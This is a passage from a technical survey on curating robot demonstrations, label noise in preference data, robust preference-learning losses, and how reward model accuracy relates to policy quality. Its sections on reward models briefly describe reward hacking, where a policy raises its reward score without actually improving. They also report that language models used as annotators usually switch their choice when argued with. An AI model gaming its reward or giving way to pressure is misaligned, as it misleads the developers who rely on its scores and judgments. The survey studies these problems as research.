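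Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, instead ask how each demonstration changes the policy's results. They train a policy on all the data, run it, and score each run R = +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action a′ in a run and every action a in a demonstration, they estimate the action influence Ψ(a′, a), which is how much giving a more weight in training would raise the log-probability of a′. They calculate this from the network's gradients without retraining it. The performance influence of a demonstration is then

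average over the runs of (R/H) × the sum of Ψ(a′, a) over all pairs of actions.

A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, or those in failed runs less likely.

Agia and colleagues tested this on a task with two good strategies. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up and putting it down, and the data contained twice as many sliding demonstrations. They then changed the distribution of weight in the bin so that sliding became unreliable. A policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time, so the demonstrations that had encouraged sliding received low scores. After CUPID removed or replaced them, the policy picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84–88% of 25 runs.

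DemInf did not solve this task. It scored the picking-up demonstrations as lower quality because they varied more, and the policy kept sliding. CUPID had an advantage in this comparison because it used the policy's failures with the altered bin, while DemInf used only the original demonstrations. But the result also shows the limit of judging a demonstration by its own properties. Both strategies were good until the bin changed, and the recordings could not show which one would keep working.

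In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Each movement appeared more often with one background colour, so the policy learned to rely on the colour. CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84%, while DemInf favoured the less variable horizontal movement and barely improved it. When clumsy demonstrations were the main problem, however, combining CUPID with a measure of quality worked better than CUPID alone.

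Work from 2026 mostly extends the influence approach. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports gains of up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on a real robot over methods that use features of states and actions. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts performance influence to large models that control robots from images and language. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) examines whether curation scores find the demonstrations that harm a policy or only those that look unusual, and finds that scores based on actions alone miss structural defects. An outlier detector may also flag a good alternative because it is rare, such as when one driver in ten passes the obstacle on the right.

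### How much variety to keep

Belkhale and colleagues argue that demonstrations should use consistent actions even when the learner can represent several. Each state appears only a few times in a typical dataset, so the learner has little evidence to work out a complicated set of choices. The opposing view is that the learner should change instead. *IIFL* (2023) used models that can represent several demonstrated behaviours to learn from supervisors who worked in different ways, and diffusion policies have since become a common choice. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until an action remains. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions, so the policy can go left on some runs and right on others instead of averaging the two.

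Results on the Square task partly support the idea that such policies need less filtering. Hejna and colleagues found that filtering with DemInf improved a plain behavioural-cloning network, while Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made diffusion policies perform worse. The two studies started with different amounts of data, so the type of policy may not be the only cause of the difference. Diffusion policies can also still need selection, since the policy that learned only to slide the bin was a diffusion policy.

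More recent work shows that these policies often drop good alternatives even when the data are balanced. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), a robot could turn a T-shaped object by pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise, and every training batch contained both directions equally. All ten training runs still produced a policy that nearly always used one direction, which varied between runs. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) attributes this loss of alternatives to how researchers construct training datasets. In one state with four possible grasps, ten samples from the paper's policy reached three of them, while ten from a comparison policy all approached the same one.

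Learning only one good behaviour is a much less serious failure than averaging two and crashing. As with Sahni and colleagues' learners, losing the other behaviour matters if the robot later needs it, for instance because something blocks the usual grasp. It also matters if the policy will later be improved by reinforcement learning that requires it to assign some probability to the demonstrator's other actions.

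Keeping both behaviours also has a drawback. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy that turns random numbers into actions smoothly cannot give much probability to many widely separated actions. Suppose a policy turns one normally distributed number into a steering angle, and any angle between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the obstacle. If the policy sometimes goes left and sometimes right, it must also produce some angles in that range. A policy that always goes left avoids these crashes, but one that goes left and right equally often will crash in at least about 4% of runs if its angle changes by at most 10 for each unit of the random number.

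Datres and colleagues also found that standard simulated robot benchmarks have few states where the demonstrations show several distinct actions, and that ordinary regression remains competitive on these benchmarks. Good results for regression on them are therefore weak evidence that averaging is safe elsewhere.

Some newer methods try to use variety only where it helps. *MARS Policy* (2026) keeps several behaviours at ambiguous decision points and acts deterministically between them. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy for autonomous driving could express both left and right turns but was inconsistent in complex city driving. Its method adds a regression objective during training to improve the network's internal representation, then uses only the diffusion part to drive. In the car example, an ideal policy would choose a side at the obstacle and keep to it.

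### Reference replies for language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model on prompts paired with reference replies. This is behavioural cloning in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The model gives every possible token a probability, so it can favour two good words without averaging them into a bad action, as a model that predicts a single steering angle might. However, scoring the model against a single reference still penalises acceptable alternatives.

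If half the references for the request for a metaphor about time call it a river and half call it a weaver, the lowest possible average loss at that word is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model reaches this by giving each word a probability of 0.5. A model that gives "river" 0.99 and "weaver" 0.01 has an average loss of 2.31, though its metaphors are just as good. The loss therefore depends on both how well the model writes and how closely it matches the writers' mix of choices.

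Scoring answers by how many words they share with a reference answer can rank a harmful answer above a good one. Suppose someone asks how to get fresh blood out of a shirt, and the reference is "Soak it in cold water". The reply "Soak it in hot water" shares four of the reference's five words, although hot water sets the stain. "Dab hydrogen peroxide on the stain" shares none, although it is reasonable advice for many fabrics.

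## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wrong comparison labels distort the rewards a model learns. The size of the distortion depends on how many labels are wrong and which pairs they belong to.

### Uniform, one-sided and item-dependent noise

Under uniform noise, every comparison label is wrong with the same probability ε, called the flip rate. Under one-sided noise, the probability depends on which option is better. For example, an annotator who favours the reply on the left makes more mistakes when the reply on the right is better. Under item-dependent noise, the probability varies from pair to pair, often because some pairs are harder to judge.

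*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that one-sided noise is equivalent to uniform noise when training a reward model. Suppose the left-hand reply is better in 80% of pairs, and the annotator labels all of those correctly but gets half of the others wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. A reward model gives a reply the same score on either side of the screen, so swapping the sides at random doesn't affect its training. After the swap, the error rate is 10% whichever side the better reply is on.

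This argument works for a bias towards one side of the screen. Nishimori and colleagues also mention an annotator who favours GPT-4's replies over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Swapping the sides does not spread out this annotator's mistakes, because they all fall on pairs in which GPT-3 wrote the better reply. This bias is therefore item-dependent, and a reward model can learn it as if it were a preference.

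### How uniform flips shrink the gaps

Let p be the probability that a person prefers option a to option b. With uniform noise, the recorded label favours a if the person preferred a and the label did not flip, or if the person preferred b and it did:

observed probability = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

The observed probability's distance from one half is therefore (1 − 2ε) times the true probability's distance, or 0.6 times when ε = 0.2.

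In the four-action state, Left is worth 10, Right 9.5 and Down 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward between two actions is the log-odds of preferring one to the other, ln(p / (1 − p)). With unlimited labels on each pair, the fitted gaps would be:

| Flip rate ε | Left and Up (tie) | Left and Right | Left and Down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 10.00 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 4.59 |
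| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Wrong labels don't change the order of the actions as long as ε is below 0.5, and tied actions stay tied. But they shrink the gap between good and bad actions the most. Without noise, the gap between Left and Down is 20 times the gap between Left and Right, and at ε = 0.2 the ratio is less than 5. At that noise level, only 80% of the labels will favor Left over Down even if everyone prefers Left, so no gap can exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

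The noisy labels also imply reward gaps that are inconsistent with each other. At ε = 0.2, the gap between Right and Down shrinks from 9.5 to 1.39. Adding the gap of 0.30 between Left and Right gives 1.69 between Left and Down, but the labels for that pair imply 1.39. No set of rewards can match all three gaps, so training can only fit them approximately.

### The same error rate on different pairs

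An overall error rate gives little idea of the damage unless one also knows which pairs it affects. Suppose half of the comparisons are between Left and Right and half are between Left and Down. In each row below, 20% of all the labels are flipped:

| Which labels flip | Left − Right | Left − Down | Order learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of both kinds | 0.30 | 1.39 | Left, Right, Down |
| 40% of those on Left and Right | 0.10 | 10.00 | Left, Right, Down |
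| 40% of those on Left and Down | 0.50 | 0.41 | Left, Down, Right |

In the second row, the wrong labels only bring the reward model's scores for two good actions even closer together. In the third row, the model ranks the disastrous action above a nearly optimal one, although most labels on each pair are still correct.

People usually make more mistakes on close pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, represent this by dividing every reward gap by a number ω before applying the logistic function. With ω = 2, the gap of 10 becomes 5 and the gap of 0.5 becomes 0.25. Unlike uniform flips, this preserves the ratio between the gaps. Real labels probably contain both kinds of error, since someone can be unsure about a close pair and also press the wrong button on an easy one.

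Im and Li also calculate how many uniform flips a model can tolerate when it trains directly on comparisons. They represent prompts as points in two clusters, with the opposite answer preferred in each. If γ measures how tightly the points cluster and N is the number of labels, the share of new pairs that the model puts in the wrong order stays near zero while

ε ≤ ½ − constant × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(ln N / N).

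With enough labels, the model can tolerate flip rates close to 50%. The factor (2 + γ)/γ is 2 for tight clusters with γ = 2 and 21 for loose ones with γ = 0.1, so the loose clusters need roughly 110 times as many labels to tolerate the same flip rate, ignoring the logarithm. The guarantee also requires the clusters to be far enough apart. It covers only the order of the answers, so a model can satisfy it and still have the shrunken gaps in the first table.

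### Choice blindness and swapped labels

Asking annotators to confirm or explain their choices could catch wrong labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice a mistake when asked to explain a choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a large public collection of human comparisons released by Anthropic. For four of the 20 pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice.

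Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Earlier experiments had found similar choice blindness with photographs of faces. The justifications fell into four groups:

| What the justification contained | Share of swaps |
| --- | --- |
| An objection that this was not the reply chosen | 9% |
| Details from the reply originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped reply | 21% |
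| Only general praise | 35.5% |

Participants had already made their choices before the page changed, so the 91% of missed swaps is not an error rate for the labels. A third of the justifications still matched the original choice, so many people may have kept their preference and either missed the swap or noticed it and said nothing. The page also hid the other reply, whereas professional labelling tools often show both. Still, the experiment suggests that asking for reasons would catch few recording mistakes.

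Replacing people with language models brings a different problem, since arguing against a model's choice often reverses it. Wu told 15 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But when Wu instead argued that the rejected reply was much better, the typical model switched to it about 91% of the time.

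Wu then trained reward models on the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF's training set, after swapping between 0 and 50% of the labels at random. One was based on DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion. Both went through the data once. DeBERTa's accuracy on 8,552 unswapped test pairs fell as follows:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
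| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

When 50% of the labels are swapped, they contain no information, and accuracy fell to chance. The average reward margin (the reward of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one) fell much faster than accuracy. DeBERTa's margin halved with 16.3% of the labels swapped, and Gemma's halved with 32.6%.

The shrinkage formula explains why accuracy and the margin behave so differently. Any flip rate above zero shrinks the gap between two replies' rewards, and so the margin, but accuracy depends only on their order, which doesn't change at flip rates below 50% if there are enough labels. A model that fitted the noisy probabilities exactly would lose at least half its margin by ε = 25%, because every gap shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − 2ε. Gemma lost half its margin only at a higher flip rate, so its rewards were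 probably still some way from an exact fit after one pass through the data.

A developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice that 10% of the labels had been swapped. Wu could detect the difference by comparing five DeBERTa models trained on swapped labels with five trained on the original ones, but developers rarely have labels they know to be clean. The rewards also depended more on length as the noise increased, with the correlation between the two rising from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30%.

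To test whether swapped labels affected the choice of replies, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. They scored 0.335 higher than random picks when no labels were swapped, and almost no higher when half were. Each reward model's scores for its own picks rose as the number of candidates grew, which would happen even with random scores, since the highest of 64 is usually above the highest of 8. Because a reward model scored the picks, the test measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

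Wu also swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward margins ("easy" pairs) or the 30% with the smallest ("hard" pairs). Swapping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping the easy ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa changed its choice on 40% of the test pairs after the hard swap, 23% after the easy swap, and 20% after a random swap of the same size.

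This is surprising, because reversing near-ties should do little harm and reversing the clearest preferences should do a lot. Wu attributes the result to close pairs supplying most of the learning signal. During training, a correctly labelled pair affects the rewards in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer, so clear pairs soon have little effect. But a clear pair with a reversed label has a large effect in the wrong direction, so Wu's explanation does not account for why the easy swap did so little damage.

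A small margin could also mean that the scoring model missed a real difference between the replies. The hard swap would then have reversed many firm preferences, but this would not explain the easy swap's mild effect. Repeating the test with pairs that people themselves consider close would give better evidence about near-ties.

### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Even HH-RLHF's original labels contain mistakes, but estimates of how many differ widely. In a 2026 paper, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab to look for suspicious labels in five public datasets:

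| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Labels flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |

Cleanlab uses a method called confident learning, which starts with a classifier's predictions for items left out of its training. For each label, the method averages the classifier's confidence in that label across the items that carry it. In the basic version, Cleanlab flags an item if the classifier's confidence in a different label is above that label's average.

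A flagged label is unexpected but not necessarily wrong. If every comparison in a dataset were an exact tie with a randomly chosen winner, the classifier would have nothing to learn, and its predictions would contradict about half the labels. The program could then flag close to 50% of the labels, even though none is a mistake. Pan and colleagues say only that the flagged items "potentially contain noisy preferences".

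The figure for HH-RLHF has another problem. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 items, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the training set, so they apparently treated each reply as a separate item labelled "preferred" or "rejected". Right should be rejected when the alternative is Left but preferred when it is Down. A classifier that sees only Right must make the same prediction in both cases, so one of the two correct labels will look suspicious. The three datasets with low rates contain ratings of individual replies, which are easier to predict without seeing the alternative. The difference between 39% and 4% may therefore be due more to the type of label than to how careful the annotators were.

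A low estimated error rate can also be misleading, because a classifier trained on consistently wrong labels would learn to predict them. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. Pan and colleagues may have used a corrected version, so this case is not a test of Cleanlab.

Im and Li cite work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF above 25%, while Wu infers 10–15% from the 63% agreement between the dataset's annotators and Anthropic's researchers. If every pair had one right answer and both groups erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%. But agreement would also be 63% if 74% of the pairs were exact ties that people broke at random and nobody made a mistake on the rest. Cleanlab's 39% is best understood as the share of replies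 with labels to which a classifier gave a low probability, and it is a poor choice for ε in the corrections that follow.

### Losses that correct for a flip rate

If the flip rate is known, an adjusted training loss can undo the shrinkage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed such a loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the reward of a reply as β times the log of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model does, where β is a constant. Let m be the reward of the reply recorded as better minus that of the other. The ordinary loss for the recorded label is L = −ln σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, and the loss for the opposite label is L′ = −ln σ(−m). The robust loss is

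((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2, this is 1.33L − 0.33L′. If the recorded label is correct, which happens 80% of the time, L is the loss for the true label. If it is wrong, L and L′ change places. Averaged over both cases, the true label's loss has a weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 and the false label's has a weight of 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, so the wrong labels cancel out. The same formula works for an ordinary reward model, with m as the difference between its two scores.

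An older method, conservative DPO, uses the loss (1 − ε)L + εL′. Adding εL′ lowers the model's confidence in every label, which shrinks the gaps further instead of restoring them.

The robust loss needs more data because each label carries less information. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to reach the same error guarantee, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. Their proof assumes that ε is known. For practical use, they suggest trying several values and choosing one by cross-validation.

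A wrong value of ε can distort the learned reward. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.2. Setting ε to 0.1 in the loss only partly corrects the gap between Left and Down, from 1.39 to 1.95. Setting it to 0.3 makes the gap grow without limit, because 80% of the labels favour Left and even perfect agreement would produce only 70% at that flip rate. Someone who mistakes legitimate variation for noise would overestimate ε in this way.

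In the main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels and gave the robust loss the correct flip rate. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the robust loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. With a separate reward model, the averages were 0.94, 0.78 and 0.87, in the same order. These conditions suited the method because the flips were uniform and the researchers had removed every pair with a reward difference of 0.1 or less. The results show that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but the test did not cover near-ties.

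Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know ε by using symmetric losses. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K for every m. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m)). With uniform flips, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

Flipping labels scales the loss and adds a constant, which doesn't change the rewards that minimise it. The method works for any flip rate below 50%, as long as the rate is the same for every pair.

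Symmetric losses have the disadvantage of discarding the sizes of the gaps. If people prefer Left to Right 62% of the time, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap between the two actions grows, just as it does for Left and Down. The table compares the fitted gaps when the true flip rate is 0.2 and the methods that need that rate are given it. The last column shows an exact tie whose ten labels happened to split 7–3.

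| Loss | Left − Right (true gap 0.5) | Left − Down (true gap 10) | Tie split 7–3 (true gap 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Conservative | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Robust | 0.50 | 10.00 | 1.61 |
| Sigmoid | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The robust loss recovers the true gaps when there are many labels, but it nearly doubles the false preference between the tied actions. The sigmoid loss is worse when both actions are acceptable, because even a small or accidental majority pushes their rewards as far apart as training allows. Nishimori and colleagues leave ties out of their analysis. They prove that learning the correct order is enough to improve on the starting policy, but their proof assumes unlimited data.

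In one of their experiments, a network learned which of two handwritten digits was larger. Without noise, its accuracy was about 90% with either the sigmoid loss or the ordinary one. With 30% of the labels flipped, it was 80.9% with the sigmoid loss and 66.2% with the ordinary one. Noise did far more damage with the ordinary loss here than in Wu's experiment, where swapping 30% of the labels led to a drop of 4.5 points. The tasks differ, but the amount of training may also matter. This network went through the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times, which gave it many chances to memorise individual wrong labels, while Wu's models went through each pair once.

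The gains with language models were smaller. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons, flipped 40% of the labels and asked GPT-4o-mini whether the model's replies were better than reference replies. On HH-RLHF, the model won 82.1% of the time with the sigmoid loss and 79.6% with ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 60.7% and 55.5%. The robust loss did no better than ordinary DPO on either dataset, even when given the true flip rate. Training made only one pass through the data, which may have been too short for the corrected gaps to develop.

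None of these losses can handle a flip rate that varies between pairs, as it usually does when some pairs are harder than others. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, allows for this by leaving out a chosen share of the training items, preferably those whose ratings conflict with the model's predictions for similar replies. With artificial noise in HelpSteer's training labels, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. The method assumes that similar replies deserve similar scores, which is not always true. "Soak it in hot water" resembles "Soak it in cold water", but only the second is good advice for a bloodstain, so SelectiveRM might discard a correct low rating for the first.

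### Separating flipped pairs from ties

A model should learn the opposite preference from a flipped label and no preference from a label on a tie. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tries to tell the two apart during training by using the policy's current reward margin m to judge each label, without assuming a flip rate.

The method converts m to a standard score z by subtracting a running average of the margins and dividing by their standard deviation. It then gives each pair three weights, "clean", "flip" and "tie", which sum to one. In a simplified version with equal starting weights and both temperatures set to 1, the weights are proportional to exp(z), exp(−z) and exp(−|z|), respectively. A pair with z = 1 is weighted 79% clean, 11% flip and 11% tie. At z = −1, the clean weight is 11% and the flip weight is 79%.

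The clean weight multiplies the ordinary loss and the flip weight multiplies the loss for the opposite label. The tie weight multiplies ln(1 + exp(|m|)), which is lowest when the rewards are equal. The method uses ordinary DPO at first, and later still uses it for pairs where no weight clearly dominates.

These rules can mishandle near-ties in two ways. If the average margin and the standard deviation are both 1, a pair with equal rewards has z = −1, so the simplified version treats it mainly as flipped. If the average margin is zero, the same pair gets three equal weights. The method treats this as uncertainty and falls back on ordinary DPO, which trains on whichever reply the annotator happened to pick.

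Results on a dataset with several human labels per pair also suggest that the tie weight has little influence. It averaged 8.1% when annotators were unanimous, 9.0% when they disagreed and 10.0% when most of them called a tie. These averages are in the expected order, but the weight was low even for pairs that most annotators called ties. Removing the tie option reduced the average win rate against ordinary DPO from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip option reduced it to 51.6%.

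The full method had an average win rate of 60.5% against ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated replies, its lead over ordinary DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. When 30% of labels were flipped, it won 61.9% of comparisons on one small set of prompts, compared with 56.9% for the next best. A reward model judged most of these comparisons, and the main results come from single runs.

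The method is much less reliable at finding individual mistakes. With 20% of the labels flipped, a random flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a random unflipped one about 73% of the time. Cho and colleagues warn against using the weights to audit the dataset. They also acknowledge that the policy's early errors may be reinforced, since the policy is used to assess the labels it is trained on. If a minority of annotators consistently prefers shorter replies and the policy has already learned to favour longer ones, the method may treat the minority's labels as flipped and train the policy on the opposite preference.

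## Whether more accurate feedback gives a better policy

Developers want accurate labels mainly because they expect them to lead to a better policy. For that to happen, accurate labels must produce an accurate reward model, a reward model that is accurate on test pairs must also rank the policy's own outputs well, and training on a good ranking must improve the policy. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

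### From labels to the policy's own outputs

Wu's experiment showed that randomly flipping labels can shrink a reward model's margins while lowering its accuracy only slightly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports the same pattern on several preference datasets. A reward model's test accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of the quality of its training labels.

Test accuracy can also misrepresent how well a reward model ranks the policy's outputs, because test pairs usually come from other language models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. They labelled comparisons with it and trained five new reward models on different mixtures of replies. The one trained only on other language models' replies correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from those models, but only 58.7% of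 pairs written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's replies ranked 63.0% and 66.0% correctly, respectively. A developer who relied on an ordinary benchmark would choose the first, which is worse at ranking what the policy writes. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving.

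### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Even on the policy's own outputs, accuracy does not show which mistakes a reward model makes. Suppose a prompt has ten replies. Nine are acceptable at τ = 1, with values from 10 down to 9.2 in steps of 0.1, and the tenth is worth 0. Model 1 reverses the order within the four best replies and within the next three, and ranks everything else correctly. Model 2 ranks the nine acceptable replies correctly but puts the worthless one first. Each model gets nine of the 45 pairwise comparisons wrong, so both are 80% accurate.

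In best-of-n selection, a developer generates n candidate replies and keeps the one with the highest score. If the candidates are all ten replies, Model 1 picks a reply worth 9.7 and Model 2 picks the one worth 0. With Model 2, generating more candidates makes the result worse. If the policy writes the worthless reply only once in 100 attempts, Model 2 will pick it 15% of the time with n = 16 and 63% of the time with n = 100.

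Reinforcement learning can have a larger effect, because it changes what the policy writes. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, as Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba explain in *PoEM* (2026). Suppose Model 2 gives the worthless reply a score of 1 and the others scores close to 0. With β = 0.2, the odds of the worthless reply rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, raising its probability from 1% to 60%. Training on Model 1 would lower the value by at most 0.8, though the policy might lose some variety.

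Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, the usual way of training language models with rewards. An error is mostly harmless if the wrong score is still below the policy's average score, because training doesn't favour such outputs. It is also harmless if the policy almost never writes the wrongly scored output, but this is guaranteed only for a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the output has to be.

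Some errors even help. In a simple version of the analysis, where training on one output doesn't directly affect the others, the training signal for an output is

probability of the output × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the signal is about 0.014 for the best output and 0.37 for the mediocre one. The policy moves towards the mediocre output 26 times as strongly as towards the best one, and may stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output −1, the policy moves directly to the best one.

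Whether this error helps depends on the tolerance. At τ = 0.2, the output worth 0.8 is acceptable, so a policy that settles on it quickly is a good result. The error helps only if the developer needs the best output and is willing to lose an acceptable one.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still be a slow teacher. Policy-gradient training depends on the differences between the scores of the outputs that the policy is likely to write, and accuracy depends only on their order. Razin and colleagues measure these differences by the reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's mean score. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

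(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds however accurate the reward model is.

To test this, they added a sixth reward model to the five described earlier. It kept the true reward's ranking but compressed the differences between scores, so it had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. The others had variances from 0.314 to 0.630, after the researchers put all the rewards on the same scale. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlations with the increase in true reward were:

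| Property of the reward model | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's replies | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other replies | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy also matters more in longer training. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward, but with enough training the gains from imperfect models level off and can reverse. In best-of-n selection, the size of the differences between rewards doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

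This creates a difficulty when most outputs are acceptable and should have similar scores. In the four-action state, suppose the learner goes Left 45% of the time, Up 45%, and Right and Down 5% each. If the reward model gives each action its true value, the variance is 4.74, of which 4.73 comes from the gap between Down and the acceptable actions and only 0.01 from differences among the acceptable ones. Once the learner stops going Down, the variance is about 0.01 and learning slows. The slowdown matters little here, because going Right 5% of the time lowers the average true value by only 0.025.

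Low variance can therefore mean that the policy is already good, or that the reward model fails to separate good outputs from bad ones. Raising the variance is a mistake in the first case. If the reward model scored Left 12 and Up 8, the variance would rise from 0.01 to 3.8 and the policy would quickly abandon Up, even though Up is as good as Left. The Ties test in *RewardBench 2* penalises this kind of spread. Reporting the variance between acceptable and unacceptable outputs separately from the variance among acceptable ones would be more useful.

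Some training algorithms also magnify small differences. GRPO, a common policy-gradient method, generates a group of replies to each prompt. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a reward model gives three correct rainbow colours nearly equal scores of 5.2, 5.0 and 4.9. GRPO turns these into 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07, about as strong a preference as it would produce from scores of 9, 6 and 3. If the group also contains a wrong answer with a score of 2, the results are 0.70, 0.55, 0.47 and −1.73, and training favours all three correct answers. Giving acceptable replies nearly equal scores therefore works as intended when the group contains a bad reply, but the algorithm can still teach an arbitrary preference when every reply is good.

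### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and policy quality with ten reward models trained on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they compared the substitute's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved by using it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. Substitutes with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

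Wen and colleagues also show when accuracy would be enough. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions, accuracy determines how much of a gain in score is real. Their equations simplify to

real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)).

The real share is 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Under these assumptions, stronger selection never lowers the expected true reward. But in the experiments it sometimes did, and some pairings were far from the predicted curve. Real errors can concentrate on particular outputs, as Model 2's error does, and a policy can then learn to produce those outputs.

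Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with *RewardBench 2*. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 replies from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the chosen replies was 0.87.

Benchmark scores were less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with PPO using each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained directly on comparisons averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as that version, so the scores could be used to identify weak reward models but not to choose the best one.

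Those results apply when the reward model and the policy have the same lineage. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model but were trained differently afterward. When Malik and colleagues trained the Tulu policy with reward models built from Llama Instruct, performance dropped significantly, even with some of the benchmark's top scorers. It also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. Other benchmarks had the same weakness. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own model with a high-scoring reward model's recipe instead of downloading the finished reward model. Two developers could get policies of different quality from identical human feedback because they trained different models on it.

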